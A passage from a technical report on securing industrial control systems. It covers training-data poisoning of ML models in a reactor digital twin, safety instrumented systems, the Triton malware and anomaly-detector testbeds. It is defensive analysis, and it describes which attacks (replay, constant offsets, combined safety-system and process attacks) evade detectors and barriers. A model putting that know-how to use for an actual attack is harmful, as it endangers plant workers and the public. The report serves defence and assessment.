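In the first attack, the training data showed the steam generator's feedwater flow at its maximum throughout. After retraining, the malfunction detector and the classifier hardly changed, but the forecasts became much less accurate. While reactor power was changing, the manually tuned forecaster's average error rose from 0.2 to 5.0, and the automatically tuned forecaster's rose from 0.014 to 7.2.

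The same false data caused opposite errors in the two versions of the forecaster. The manually tuned version predicted too little flow, which could lead a controller to add water until the steam generator overfilled. The other version predicted 210 kilograms per second too much, which could lead a controller to cut the water until the steam generator dried out. A defender who knew only that the data was false could not have predicted which hazard to expect.

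In the second attack, false live data about a feedwater valve's position was enough to bring about an unnecessary reactor trip. The third changed the models themselves and had much less effect, partly because retraining overwrites such changes. That protection is weak in a plant that seldom retrains. The team then ranked the three targets:

| Target | Likelihood | Risk, manually tuned models | Risk, automatically tuned models |
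|---|---|---|---|
| Live data | High | High | High |
| Training data | Medium | High | Lower |
| Models | Low | Lower | Lower |

The ranking is more convincing than the individual ratings. Spirito and Lamb judged impact by the change in a model's accuracy, yet they rated the training-data risk lower for the automatically tuned models, whose forecasts suffered more. They reasoned that safety systems would trip the reactor before serious damage, but those systems would also protect the manually tuned models. *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, the journal article on the same work, concludes that neither version is inherently more secure.

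The testbed also had no learned controller. The design included a fourth model to choose control actions, but the team left it out and inferred the actions from the other models' outputs. The overfilling and drying out are therefore predictions of what a controller would do. A closed-loop test might show that the forecaster's error grows as the plant responds to it, or that the malfunction detector detects the upset in time.

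Spirito and Lamb expect the false training data to lead to a shutdown and an investigation. Relief valves and water injection would compensate for the wrong commands, so an attacker who wanted to overheat the fuel would have to disable those safety systems too.

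## Independent safety instrumented systems as the last barrier

The tank relies on its float switch, just as the reactor in the digital-twin study relies on its safety systems. The switch acts at 1.5 m in the frozen-reading attack, the slow drift, the replay and the attack on the poisoned detector, because the liquid itself lifts the float.

### Safety integrity levels

Each job an SIS does, such as closing the tank's inlet at 1.5 m, is a safety function. Engineers grade these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment. The table's middle column applies to functions needed at most once a year, and the last column to functions needed more often or constantly.

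| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 |

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites Siemens' figures for an emergency stop. The safety controller has 2 dangerous failures per billion hours, its input module has 1 and its output module has 2. The total of 5 leaves most of the SIL 3 allowance for the stop button and the switches that cut the power.

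The float switch belongs in the middle column. A stuck float shows no sign of failure until someone tests it or the liquid reaches it, so the chance of a hidden failure grows from zero after each test. For a part that fails at a steady rate, the average chance of failing when needed is approximately

failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Suppose the switch sticks once in 250 years, the shut-off valve sticks once in about 60 years, and a technician tests both every year. On average, the switch is stuck 0.2% of the time and the valve 0.8%, so the function fails about one in every hundred times it is needed, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Testing every six months would halve that probability and put the function in SIL 2.

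An attacker can strike when failure is more likely than average. The chance of failure is about one in fifty just before a yearly test, and failure is certain while the switch is out for repair.

These figures cover only random failures, not design errors such as a valve that closes too slowly. The shut-off valve must close within 100 seconds if the pump is running. If the pump has stopped, the level rises 2 millimetres per second and the valve must close within 50 seconds.

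### Two barriers and an attacker

The rule that closes the inlet when the pressure gauge reads 1.4 m (SC-20) gives the tank a second barrier. If it also fails one time in a hundred, and the two barriers fail independently, they fail together one time in 10,000.

Even without an attacker, something may link them. Caustic solution can crystallise in cold weather, for example, and a crust could block the gauge and jam the float on the same night. Engineers allow for this with a factor β, the share of failures that affect both barriers at once. The Siemens example assumes a β of 0.1 for its emergency stop. With the same value and p = 0.01, the tank's two barriers fail together with probability

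βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

That is about one time in 925, eleven times as often as the simple product suggests.

If an attacker can disable both barriers, they fail together every time. The table assumes that an accident would overfill the tank once in ten years and that an attack occurs once in a thousand years. It leaves out β. The attack rate is invented, and no owner could estimate it reliably.

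| Barriers, each failing one time in a hundred | Overflow from accidents alone | Overflow from accidents and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge rule and float switch; the attacker can disable both | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 990 years |
| The same, plus a third barrier the attacker can also disable | Once in 10 million years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Gauge rule and float switch; the attacker can disable only the rule | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 50,000 years |

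The third barrier makes accidental overflows a hundred times rarer but hardly changes the total overflow rate. Keeping the float switch out of the attacker's reach cuts that rate by a factor of fifty and requires no new equipment.

### What must be separate

A barrier is only as independent as its least separate part, so an analyst has to check each part in turn.

| Part | Independent arrangement on the tank | What would link it to the control system |
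|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The liquid lifts the float | A trip that uses the PLC's level reading |
| Logic | The switch is wired straight to the valve, with no program | A trip rule that runs in the PLC |
| Valve | The shut-off valve is separate from the PLC's inlet valve | A trip that closes the inlet valve, which may have jammed open |
| Power | A spring shuts the valve when its supply fails | A valve that needs power to close, on the PLC's supply |
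| Network | None | A two-way link that reports the switch's state to the historian |
| Engineering workstation | None | One laptop that programs both the PLC and a safety controller |
| Staff | The technician who tests the switch does not maintain the PLC | One person who can misadjust or disable both |

The gauge rule has its own sensor and wire but runs in the PLC, so it fails the logic check. It is still worth having, but the owners should not count it as a second SIS. Many plants need safety logic more complicated than a float can provide, such as a burner shutdown sequence, so they use programmable safety controllers. These need a workstation and often a network, which makes the last rows of the table much harder to satisfy.

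### Triton, 2017

In 2017, intruders reached the programmable safety controllers of a refinery. US documents do not name the site, but Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved from the business network through the plant network to the safety system, where they installed the Triton malware. It altered the software in the memory of Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers and gave the intruders complete remote control of the SIS.

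The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the indictment of an employee of a Russian state research institute. The indictment alleges that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally. In STPA terms, the operators' process model would still have included a working SIS.

Errors in the malware led several controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant into its safe state, and the investigation of that shutdown uncovered the intruders. The *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2022) from OFSI, the British Treasury's sanctions office, cites evidence that the attackers caused the shutdown inadvertently and were seeking a highly dangerous physical outcome, possibly an explosion. The notice reports that the shutdown lasted over a week, whereas CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures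 of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* reports that it lasted several days.

The indictment lists two emergency shutdowns. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the first came within minutes of the installation of an early version of Triton. That shutdown protected the plant but evidently did not remove the intruders, who were still in the network several weeks later, collecting passwords from the historian server. The FBI adds that after the August attack they got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

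Triton shows that attackers can reach an SIS, and that the controllers' self-checks may be the only remaining defense when separation has failed. Those checks caught malware that contained errors, but they might not have caught a version without them. Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in a version it released in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use and that someone could design a similar attack on other manufacturers' systems.

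A disabled SIS does no harm while the process runs normally. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes a US analysis that makes this point and adds that the malware could be very damaging if combined with a second attack on the process itself. An analyst who considers unsafe control actions one at a time will therefore underrate UCA-9, in which the float switch does not close its valve. UCA-9 has to be assessed together with UCA-4, in which the PLC keeps filling the tank.

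Triconex controllers have a physical key switch, and some of the refinery's units accepted new programs only with the key in the "program" position. According to Dark Reading, others had been left in that position, including the one the intruders used first. If the tank's owners replaced the float switch with a programmable safety controller, the analyst would add:

- UCA-51: The engineer leaves the safety controller's key in the "program" position after finishing a change [H-1].
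- UCA-52: The plant manager restarts the process after an unexplained trip, before anyone has examined the safety controller [H-1].

The FBI and the Canadian centre both pass on the maker's advice to isolate the safety network, connect the workstation to nothing else, lock the cabinets and display an alarm whenever a key is in "program". Applied to the tank, and extended to cover the first shutdown, this gives:

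- SC-24: The float switch must act directly on the shut-off valve, with no programmable device between them, and a spring must shut the valve if power or signal fails.
- SC-25: If the owners do fit a programmable safety controller, its readings may leave the safety network only through a one-way device, and nothing may come back.
- SC-26: A supervisor must hold the key, and the operator's display must show an alarm while it is in "program".
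- SC-27: After an unexplained trip, the process must stay stopped until engineers have reloaded the safety controller from copies stored offline.
- SC-28: Every six months, a technician who does not maintain the PLC must lift the float and confirm that the valve shuts within 50 seconds.

SC-27 requires a reload because a compromised controller might return a clean copy of its program to anyone who inspects it. The constraint is burdensome because some trips are never explained. The owners may prefer to apply it only to trips that the safety controller caused.

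### Standards on learned safety functions

The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, is still in force. *AI at work* (2021) found that it did not consider the specifics of AI, let alone systems that learn. In one table, the use of AI to correct errors was neither recommended nor discouraged at SIL 1. Final voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, which still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The sector standard for process plants is IEC 61511. VDE Verlag's *IEC 61511:2026 SER* (2026) is a June 2026 bundle of all its parts, which does not necessarily mean that any part has changed.

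ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI by how well engineers can check it and how it is used, as Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. They can do so only partly for class II, and existing techniques are not enough for class III. The six usage levels run from A1, where the AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it is outside the safety function and cannot affect it.

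A model of the tank with two fitted filling rates would probably fall in class I, because an engineer can check both rates against the rated flows, but a large neural network would not. The report's introduction, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), makes the same distinction between models that rest on a known scientific relationship and models that do not. It also warns that continued learning moves a function away from the behaviour that engineers tested, and that a model can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. If owners retrain a detector every month, its safety evidence is therefore valid only until the next retraining.

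The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 builds on these classes. According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, Part 1 applies to class I algorithms, and to class II only with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, with no such route for class III. Part 1 also requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard analysis, which gives owners a reason to do an STPA-Sec. It leaves detailed security requirements to other standards.

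TS 22440 is the successor to the 2024 report and is to contain requirements as well as advice. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* outlines its first part, which covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that voting on the committee draft of Part 3, the worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft in October. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears on schedule, its rule for class II may therefore refer to a specification that has not yet been published.

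### Whether a learned function may earn safety credit

Owners give a barrier safety credit when they count it in the calculation that shows the risk is low enough. Flehmig and colleagues leave the AI out of that calculation in their design for filling ships with compressed hydrogen. Learned models estimate the size of a leak and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early and avoid a costly emergency shutdown. If the gas reaches a flammable concentration, a conventional controller shuts everything down regardless of the forecast. They argue that a fault in the AI might cause unnecessary action but does not compromise safety.

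That argument holds if the model is wrong but not if the sensor readings are, because usage level D separates the AI from the shutdown function but may still let them share sensors. In this design, both take the same hydrogen readings, so someone who falsified the readings downwards would disable the warning and the shutdown together.

Other researchers want a way to give learned functions safety credit. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one for cars, where safety levels run from A to D. It pairs a complex AI function at level D with a simpler monitor, which engineers can verify to a lower level such as B, and with a verified switch to a safe state. If the AI fails silently, the monitor detects the failure and triggers the switch. Most of the credit seems to rest on the monitor and the safe state, as with the rule-based layer over the tank's learned controller.

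*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) argues that conventional safety standards have failed to address machine learning, and favours assurance cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) considers integrity levels insufficient without STPA or an assurance case, because some dangerous behaviour arises only when subsystems interact.

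Any credit given to a detector must be a number backed by evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one event in a hundred, its owners must see it catch about 300 independent events without a miss. For one in a thousand, they need about 3,000. A tank that overfills once in ten years will never produce that many events, so they have to come from simulation. The calculation also assumes that future events resemble the tested ones, but an attacker looks for events that the tests left out.

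Crediting the detector can also lead the owners to install a less reliable switch. Suppose they need their barriers to fail together no more than one time in a hundred, which the float switch achieves alone. If they credit the detector with stopping nine overfillings in ten, a cheaper switch that fails one time in ten is enough in their calculation. An attack that evades the detector then has a one-in-ten chance of causing an overflow. The owners lose little by giving the detector no credit where a simple instrument can measure the limit, as on the tank. The case for credit is stronger where no simple instrument can, for instance when a system has to recognise a person in a camera image.

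### What an SIS cannot stop

Each safety function protects against crossing one limit. If an attacker freezes the tank's reported level at 1.05 m when the true level is 1.0 m, the PLC keeps the inlet shut and the true level falls 0.8 m to the pump's minimum of 0.2 m in 13 minutes 20 seconds, without moving the float switch. A second switch near the bottom could stop the pump before it is damaged (L-3), but this would stop the process (L-4). Neither switch helps when the PLC opens the inlet while a maintenance crew is exposed to it, because the level is normal at that moment.

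Slow damage may never push a process variable past its trip limit. Stuxnet's speed attack strained the centrifuges' rotors while their protection system kept working. A compressor that runs for weeks at a resonant speed similarly wears out its bearings, and a vibration switch set to catch a sudden failure may not act until the bearings fail. Some losses have no trip limit, such as the output the simulated desalination plant lost because of a false pressure reading.

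For some processes the trip itself does harm, as with a reactor that loses its coolant when a valve shuts.

Grids are the hardest case because they have no single safe state. The tank can sit safely for hours with its inlet shut, but a grid has to match generation to demand continuously. Opening a breaker protects one line and pushes its load onto others, and disconnecting a generator means the rest have to make up the difference, which is how individual trips spread the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Owners can give each line and machine an independent relay, but no device can make the whole grid safe the way a float switch does for the tank. The closest equivalent is automatic load shedding, which disconnects blocks of customers when the frequency drops, causing a smaller blackout to prevent a larger one.

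## Testing the scenarios on plant and grid testbeds

The alarm times for the tank come from calculations on a simplified model. An owner also needs to know whether a detector fitted to a real plant's data would raise the alarm, and how many false alarms it would produce. The closest published test of scenarios from a hazard analysis comes from Argonne National Laboratory, where Blakely ran detectors on data from a loop that circulates molten sodium.

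### From a loss scenario to an experiment

The steps below follow Blakely's method, with the tank's slow drift as an illustration.

1. Name the control flaw. In the drift scenario for UCA-4, the PLC acts on a level that someone has falsified between the sensor and the PLC.
2. Choose the signals. Blakely writes each disturbance in terms of roles and assigns instruments to them at each plant. For the drift, the roles are a level that moves, a valve command that should respond and a pump signal that should not.
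3. Bound the disturbance by the range each signal occupies in the plant's own records.
4. Fix the false-alarm budget before seeing any result.
5. Measure the share of disturbed readings that the detector flags. For a scenario with a deadline, also measure how soon the first alarm comes.

In the third step, Blakely draws the size of each disturbance at one of four severity tiers. If a signal's permitted range starts at ℓ and has width S, the drawn value is

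x = ℓ + S × b

where b is a random number between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution. Two parameters, α and β, decide whether the draws gather in the middle of the range or at its ends. In the two lower tiers they come from the signal's mean μ, as a fraction of the range, and a target variance v:

α = μν, β = (1 − μ)ν, where ν = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1

Tier 1 uses the signal's own variance, so its draws look like ordinary operation. Tier 2 uses a variance of (1/6)² for every signal. Tier 3 pushes most draws to the ends of the range, and tier 4 does the same after widening the range by ten standard deviations on each side.

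Suppose the tank's historian shows levels between 0.9 and 1.1 m, with a mean of 1.0 m and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre.

| Tier | α and β | Range of false levels | Standard deviation of false levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 0.9 to 1.1 m | 1 cm |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9 to 1.1 m | 3.3 cm |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.1 m | 7.5 cm |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 m | 15 cm |

Blakely reports detection mainly at tier 2, where the values are often far from normal operation but stay within the range, so a simple limit alarm would not go off.

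The tiers measure how unusual the values are, not how much harm they do. A reading frozen at 0.95 m falls well inside every range in the table but still overflows the tank. The opposite mistake is to alter a test reading until it no longer represents an attack. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* reports that common measures of robustness cannot detect this mistake. If a tester moves the tank's false level toward the true one, the detector eventually raises no alarm, but the PLC no longer overfills the tank. The analyst should therefore confirm that each disturbance would still cause the unsafe control action it represents.

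The bounds could also come from physics. *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, April 2026), a plan for the Argonne work, listed ten constraints, such as keeping the temperature between 100 and 300 °C. The October study instead took each signal's range from the plant's records, because the plant has no declared limits for individual signals.

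In the fourth step, a budget of 0.1% on 10,000 normal readings allows ten false alarms, so the tester picks the lowest threshold that no more than ten of those readings exceed. A detector with very few distinct scores may have no useful threshold at that rate. One of Blakely's detectors produced about 11 different scores across 11,503 normal readings, so he left it out of the comparisons at fixed budgets.

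### Nine disturbances on a sodium loop

The sodium loop has 143 signals. For comparison, Blakely used the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 53 signals. He tested eleven detectors, which fall into four families:

- four classical statistical methods, including PCA;
- two neural networks;
- two that learn how signals depend on one another;
- three that learn a causal graph of the signals.

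All of them trained on undisturbed data from their own process and kept the same settings throughout.

A companion Argonne report from September 2026, ANL-26/38, maps the control flaws in the facility's STPA to the nine disturbances. The October paper describes each disturbance in one line, and the flaws in the table below are illustrative inferences from those descriptions. The other columns show the share of disturbed readings flagged by the best classical detector and the best neural detector, at tier 2 and a 0.1% budget.

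| Disturbance | Flaw it could represent | Plant: classical / neural | Simulator: classical / neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated thermocouples | Several false temperatures agree with one another | 1.00 / 0.12 | No such equipment |
| Flow oscillation | Flow feedback swings artificially | 0.06 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.34 |
| Operator mimicry | Forged targets resemble an operator's | 1.00 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.01 |
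| Oscillatory instability | Something drives a control loop towards instability | 1.00 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.90 |
| Physics-consistent change | Linked readings are false but obey the plant's physics | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.41 |
| Physics violation | A reading sticks at an implausible value | 1.00 / 0.10 | No such equipment |
| Precision decay | Feedback becomes coarser and noisier | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.79 |
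| Replay | Old feedback replaces new | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Sensor drift | Feedback drifts and drops out | 1.00 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

On the simulator, the classical family reached 1.00 on six of seven disturbances, and the neural family reached at least 0.89 on two. On the plant, the neural family passed 0.10 on only four of nine disturbances. Most of the loss between simulator and plant was in the learned detectors, since the classical family still reached 1.00 on seven of the nine plant disturbances. The classical family collapsed only on flow oscillation, from 1.00 to 0.06, which Blakely does not explain. The simulated process and the plant also differ in other ways, so we cannot conclude from this comparison that simulation caused the gap.

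These rates are per reading, not per attack. At one reading every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.10 means about 12 alarms during an hour-long disturbance, compared with about one false alarm every eight hours. An operator might well notice the difference. But if a tank overflows in ten minutes, there are only 20 readings before it does, and the rates do not show whether the alarms come early or late.

No detector in any family caught the replay, which matches the tank result. When a plant runs steadily, data from an earlier hour looks much like current data.

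Change-point detection, which scores how fast each signal is changing, had two other blind spots. Blakely measured them with AUC, the chance that a random disturbed reading scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding a constant to a signal does not alter its rate of change, and the AUC on the physics-consistent disturbance was 0.500. A stuck sensor's reading varies less than a healthy sensor's, which carries some noise, and the AUC for the stuck sensor was about 0.44. PCA, which compares levels, scored 1.0000 on the stuck sensor. The tank's frozen reading would also get a lower change-point score than a normal reading.

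The ranking of the detectors depended more on the disturbance than on the plant. Blakely compared rankings with a coefficient that is 1 when two rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The coefficient was typically 0.60 between the two processes for the same disturbance, but 0.42 between two disturbances on the plant. With so few detectors the difference is uncertain, but it is still a reason to take test disturbances from a hazard analysis, because a convenient set of attacks could lead an owner to choose the wrong detector.

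### Why the 2025 scores looked different

A year earlier, Argonne's *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored detectors by AUC alone. It used the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), probably the same facility as the later study. METL has no nuclear core. Its cold trap cools sodium so that impurities crystallise out. Too little cooling leaves them in, and too much can freeze the sodium in the loop.

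The team built 12 scenarios from a list of attack techniques, not from an analysis of unsafe control actions. Change-point detection had the highest average AUC at 0.785, followed by a forecasting neural network at 0.636, a dependency detector at 0.621 and an autoencoder at 0.580. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on the same work, reports identical averages but for 15 scenarios and 300 runs instead of 12 scenarios and 243 runs, so one set of counts is probably wrong.

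An AUC of 0.785 gives little information about the detection rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate. The next table converts AUC into detection rates, assuming that normal and disturbed scores both follow bell curves of the same width.

| AUC | Disturbed readings flagged at a 0.1% budget | At a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.643 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 0.785 | 2% | 11% |
| 0.85 | 5% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 83% |
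| 0.999 | 90% | 98% |

The average AUC for replay in 2025 was 0.643, which is compatible with the 0.00 of 2026. The conference paper suggests that attacks with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 are detectable enough for automated responses. On the same assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 that flags half the disturbed readings would also flag 7% of normal ones, far too many for a detector that can trip equipment.

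The two studies also used different training data. The neural networks in the 2025 study trained only on the most variable periods, which left out 80% to 90% of steady operation, while every detector in the 2026 study trained on the full record. Severity level hardly affected detection in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 study the average AUC on the plant rose from tier 1 to tier 4 for nine of the eleven detectors. The change-point blind spot had already appeared in the 2025 study, because rounding readings such as 23.47291 °C to 23.5 °C made the attacked data look steadier than the genuine data.

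### Recordings that cannot respond

Both Argonne studies edit copies of recorded data, which protects the sodium loop and keeps an exact record of normal operation for comparison. However, the rest of the data does not change in response to the edits. Blakely notes this limitation for actuator commands but leaves open whether it makes detection easier or harder.

The tank example suggests that editing a recording makes drift easier to detect when the sensor is inside a control loop. In the real scenario, the PLC responds to the drifting readings and keeps the reported level near 1.0 m. If a tester instead takes another millimetre off each successive reading in a recording, the recorded valve commands do not change, and the edited level falls to 0.7 m after 50 minutes. Almost any detector would catch that drop, but a real attack would never produce it. This may partly explain the classical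 family's 1.00 on sensor drift.

In the 2025 report, the team added 5 °C to one thermocouple's recorded readings, which put them above the 250 °C set point at which a pipe heater should turn off. The heater stayed on because its controller had received the true temperature, and the team treated the mismatch as a way to tell an attack from a faulty sensor. If an attacker altered the reading before it reached the controller, however, the heater would turn off, just as it would with a faulty sensor, and the sodium could cool towards freezing. Comparing the heater's state with the recorded temperature therefore works only against values altered after the controller has used them.

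Blakely names several further limits:

- The disturbances are synthetic, so they do not show what real attackers do.
- They do not adapt to the detector. An attacker who keeps each reading within its tolerance, as in the drift on the tank, would do better.
- Nearly all the plant's record is steady operation. Blakely expects that learned models might overtake the classical ones at a plant that often changes state.
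- He set the thresholds on data the detectors had trained on, so the false-alarm rate in use could exceed 0.1%.

### The SWaT water plant

In the attacks on the SWaT testbed in Singapore, researchers altered live signals and the plant physically responded, which a recording cannot do. SWaT is a small working water treatment plant with six stages, from raw-water intake through chemical dosing and ultrafiltration to reverse osmosis and backwashing. Its best-known dataset has one reading a second from each of 51 sensors and actuators, over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. The researchers listed 41 attacks, 36 of which had a physical effect.

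The team does not seem to have done a hazard analysis before the attacks. It sorted them by how many stages and devices each one touched. Each entry names an intended effect, such as a tank overflow, but the list is not a systematic pass from losses through every command. Any dangerous command that the team's attacker model did not suggest would be missing, and detectors would not be tested against it.

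Earlier results on SWaT from rules and learned models are hard to compare. Adepu and Mathur counted the attacks that their physical rules caught, whereas Ozbek and colleagues counted the attack records that their detectors missed, and neither team measured detection at a budget fixed in advance.

The labels add to the difficulty because they mark when an attack was running but not how long the plant took to recover. If someone overfills a tank for ten minutes and stops, the level stays abnormal for some time afterwards, but the dataset labels those readings normal. If a detector correctly keeps flagging them, those flags are counted as false alarms.

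Some studies also count a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any one of its readings. Under this rule, a detector that flags 0.5% of readings at random would be credited with detecting more than 99% of attacks that last 1,000 readings. Blakely notes that reviews of the field find flaws in benchmark datasets that inflate reported detection.

The share of attack readings also affects F1. Attacks make up about 12% of the records from the four attack days, so a detector that flags 70% of attack readings and 1% of normal ones would score 0.79 there. At a plant with one hour of attack a year, the same detector would score about 0.02.

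### Power-grid tests

The grid tests of learned detectors described earlier used simulated networks or simulated faults, such as the 14-bus and 118-bus systems of Hoque and colleagues. Of the public testbeds that Blakely lists, HAI is the closest to a power system. It connects real controllers to a simulation of steam-turbine and pumped-storage generation, but it does not reproduce a network of power lines. Friedberg's STPA-SafeSec study analysed a grid case but did not include a learned detector.

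Grid testers must choose the budget for false indications more carefully than plant testers, because grid devices decide at very different speeds. The line detectors of Oelhaf and colleagues check a new window every 2.5 milliseconds. At one false indication per 1,000 windows, continuous operation would produce about 34,600 false indications a day, compared with about three for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. Limiting the line detector to three a day would require a budget of about one per 11.5 million windows, which no existing test is large enough to check.

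For example, a tester could turn the false-data attack on state estimation into an experiment. The unsafe control action is that the control centre cuts a generator's output to relieve an overload that does not exist. The tester falsifies readings from the meters on the lines that feed the estimate of that overload. Every false value must stay within the set of flows that the grid has shown over a year and fit the grid's equations. The tester then counts how often the false data leads the dispatch software to cut the generator before any alarm sounds, because a detection rate alone would not tie the test to a loss.

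### ARCADE and unsafe commands

The Argonne tests measure detection but not consequences. ARCADE, from Sandia National Laboratories, measures consequences by sending unsafe control actions directly to a reactor simulator and recording which ones push the plant past a safety limit. It includes no learned detector. A later stage of the analysis addresses how an intruder could send these actions.

Hahn, Beauchaine and colleagues (2025), in *ARCADE Analysis Methods & Validation Pathway*, tried it on Asherah, a simulated pressurised water reactor from the University of São Paulo. Asherah has 35 valves, pumps and other controls. ARCADE drove each to its lowest and highest setting, and 17 of these 70 actions crossed a limit. It then ran every pair of the remaining actions, except pairs on the same control, and 493 of the 1,358 pairs crossed a limit. The work took about 48 hours on one 32-core server.

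Each of those 493 pairs combines two actions that did no harm alone, so an analyst working through the table of unsafe control actions row by row would have missed them all. The share is probably higher than at a real reactor, because Asherah is a simplified model that lacks some of a plant's controllers and alarms.

The results also depend on which losses the team counts. When it counted only damage to the reactor, the coolant pumps and the pressurizer mattered most, and the condensers hardly mattered. An owner concerned about lost output would get a different ranking of components from the same runs.

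Engineers can also use ARCADE to test remedies. Hahn (2026), in *ARCADE & Tier 1 Analysis*, describes a malicious opening of the pressurizer's relief valve, which caused harm by itself in the simulation. The team added a rupture disc, a plate that bursts only at excessive pressure, in line with the valve. Opening the valve at normal pressure then released nothing, but the valve could still relieve a real overpressure. Hahn acknowledges that the change might not suit the plant's operations.

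So far the search covers only one of the four types of unsafe control action, a command given when it is not needed. ARCADE can now also withhold commands, but the search does not yet include this, and timing is not yet covered. The number of combinations rises steeply. For example, there are more than 75 million ways to choose five actions out of 100.

To avoid simulating every combination of actions, ARCADE can add up how far each action moved the plant by itself and simulate only the combinations whose total would cross a limit. In the tank example, holding the inlet open raises the level to 1.5 m, where the float switch closes its valve. Disabling the float switch has no effect while the PLC keeps the level at 1.0 m. The two effects add up to a level of 1.5 m, which is below the rim, so the shortcut would skip the pair even though the two actions together overflow the tank. It would also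 miss an attack on a safety system followed by one on the process, for the same reason. Hahn and colleagues argue that later rounds keep some chance of trying any combination, and they plan to check the search against an exhaustive one.

ARCADE's harmful pairs would make good disturbances for a detector test. A tester could also measure whether the first alarm comes early enough for someone to act. ARCADE reports when each variable reached its worst value, not when it crossed the limit, so the tester would first have to find the crossing time in the simulation data.

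### From a testbed to a working plant

Some detector failures seen on testbeds should recur on any plant. Replaying recorded data defeats a detector if the recording supplies all its inputs, and a constant offset defeats one that scores only rates of change. Good detection scores are less likely to carry over. Blakely cites an earlier benchmark by Hartung and colleagues, who ran thirty methods on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and two pilot plants and also found much lower scores on real data. A plant owner can use published results to rule out a detector, but not to predict how often the chosen one will catch an attack.

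According to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), nuclear plants have so little data from power changes that anomaly detectors may raise false alarms during them. The detectors are currently turned off during these changes, so they miss anything that happens then.

Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent decisions without a false alarm, by the same calculation as for missed events. If the tank's detector makes a decision every 30 seconds and a startup lasts an hour, collecting them takes 25 startups. Until they have this evidence, the owners could leave the detector running but remove its authority to trip.

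None of these experiments tests the last barrier. The 2025 Argonne setup had no safety instrumented system, and the 2026 study measured only detection. The tank's owners can test theirs directly, with two more constraints:

- SC-29: During startup, shutdown and pump changeover, the detector may only inform, until it has run through 25 hours of that phase without a false alarm.
- SC-30: Once a year, with water in the tank instead of caustic, an engineer must feed the PLC a fixed level of 0.95 m. The detector alarm and the gauge alert must both sound within two minutes, and the float switch must stop the filling.

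SC-30 tests the controller, the detector and the liquid together, which is impossible with an edited recording. The engineer must first recalibrate the pressure gauge, because water is less dense than caustic solution and the gauge would otherwise read too low.
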